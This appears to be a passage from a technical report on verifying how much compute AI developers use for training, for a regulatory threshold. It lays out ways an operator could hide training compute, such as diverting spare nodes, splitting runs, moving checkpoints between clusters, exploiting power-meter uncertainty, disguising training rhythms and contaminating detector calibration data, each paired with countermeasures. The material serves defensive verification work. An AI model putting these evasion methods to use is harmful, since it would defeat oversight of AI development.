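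The Commission's reporting rules allow an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, which is much too loose to reveal a diversion of this kind. For a run that used the whole cluster for 90 days at 40% utilization, that margin is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times what the 280 nodes could do at the same utilization.

In practice, most of the 280 nodes would really be broken. The diverted ones would also need a network connection to each other, or a training method that tolerates slow links.

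### Repeated work, replacements and shared clusters

When a job repeats steps after a crash, its chips do the operations twice. Both times belong in the bound, even though the model gained nothing from the first attempt. The Commission's other method of estimation can miss this. For many language models, it multiplies the number of parameters P by the number of training tokens D, the pieces of text the model learns from:

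C ≈ 6 · P · D

If D counts each token in the finished run only once, it omits the steps repeated after a crash. The Commission exempts some repeated work, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory, but its list of exemptions doesn't mention steps lost in a crash. An agreement would have to specify whether those steps count toward the total.

Some computing outside the training job also counts toward the total. If a developer generates its own training data and doesn't publish it, the Commission includes the computing used to generate it, even for samples the developer threw away. The verifier's list must therefore include the machines that generated the data.

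Spares can make the bound very loose. If the example cluster held back 11% as spares, as Reflection did in its racks, those spares could do 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at peak.

Replacements may be faster or slower than the chips they replace. Suppose eight H100s work for 80 days and eight A100s replace them for the last 10. The Commission's formula for mixed hardware weights each chip type by the number of units, so it would give the two types' peak speeds equal weight. If the developer applied that average to all 90 days, the total would be 29% too low. The epoch sum avoids this error because it counts each chip's speed only while that chip is a member.

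Clock errors affect the total only for chips that join or leave, since the time of a chip in both epochs is counted in one or the other. Suppose a replica of 8,192 GPUs leaves or returns 160 times a day, and the recorded time is always wrong by one second in the operator's favor. Over 90 days, this adds up to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the EU threshold. A one-minute error would total 70% of the threshold. For a safe upper bound, the verifier should use the earliest time a chip could have joined and the latest it could have left.

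When several runs share a cluster, an operator could report one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as two runs of 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The verifier can check for this using the signed checkpoint hashes, because separate runs should have separate chains that go back to different starting weights. If two programs use one GPU at the same time, the verifier has to count the GPU's full peak toward both runs to get a safe bound, even though the combined total then exceeds what the GPU could do.

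An operator could also stay under the threshold on each of two clusters by moving a half-trained model from one to the other. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on, so each signed checkpoint record could include a running total of compute, which the second cluster would add to. To stop an operator from presenting the moved model as new, the verifier could require every new run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate.

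### Checks on what the chips did

Sensors could show whether chips that are restarting or waiting are really idle. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a test on one H200 with a detector trained only on permitted work, which in this case was idling and running a finished model. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

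The method depends on clean recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training.

Measuring how much a chip computed is harder than detecting training, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss on an A100. The operator can run its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else:

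hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) · declared operations + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

Each r is the energy used per operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else. Declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers the chip multiplied, while hidden 8-bit work could use as little as 0.51.

In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The energy saved on that work could power hidden work equal to 90% of the capacity, and the uncertainty about other energy use could allow another 26%. The total of 116% just fits into the remaining 58% of the time because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In an actual attack, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the capacity.

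The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier has much more information and the hidden work is of a known kind. Among other things, the verifier would need an independent reading of the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can obtain today. If the 5.9% bound held for the example cluster, hidden work could still reach 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak in 90 days. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the bound from one chip to many.

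A single meter for a whole data center would be much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Synchronous training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work per step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

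The researchers had no measurements from a real data center. They also looked for a main run that made up 90% of the site's computing load, and they treated small training runs, which totaled 5% of the load, as background. A hidden job on 280 nodes would use about 2% of the cluster's power, so their method would probably miss it.

Re-running samples of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust would address a different gap, by showing that the declared training really took place. The verifier could then estimate how many GPU-hours the job should have needed and compare this with the hours available. Baker and colleagues describe the calculation as

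GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

A small error in the verifier's estimate of utilization can change the apparent amount of unused compute by enough for a large training run. Suppose an honest operator uses all 216 million GPU-hours of the example cluster's 90 days at 40% utilization, but the verifier thinks 42% was achievable. The declared work then accounts for only 95% of the hours, and the operator appears to have had enough time left for a hidden run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier instead assumes 40% and the operator secretly achieves 42%, the operator can actually hide a run of that size.

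Petrie and Aarne propose reducing the dependence on utilization by having a secure processor log each chip's work and recompute random samples. This is still a plan, and they expect one of the software tools alone to take about four person-years.

Network taps inside the cluster could show which chips exchange data with each other, and so which run each chip belongs to. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable taps as an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing a cluster's traffic, which would help with runs that move between clusters because a checkpoint arriving over the network would leave a record. The design is better at exposing data secretly sent out than data secretly brought in, because customers' requests can contain almost anything. Nobody appears to have built the hashing device yet, though its designers think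 a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The absent term still depends on custody records and inspections, because none of these devices can measure a GPU that has left the building. The devices also don't cover an undeclared data center, where about 3,250 H100s at 40% utilization could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.
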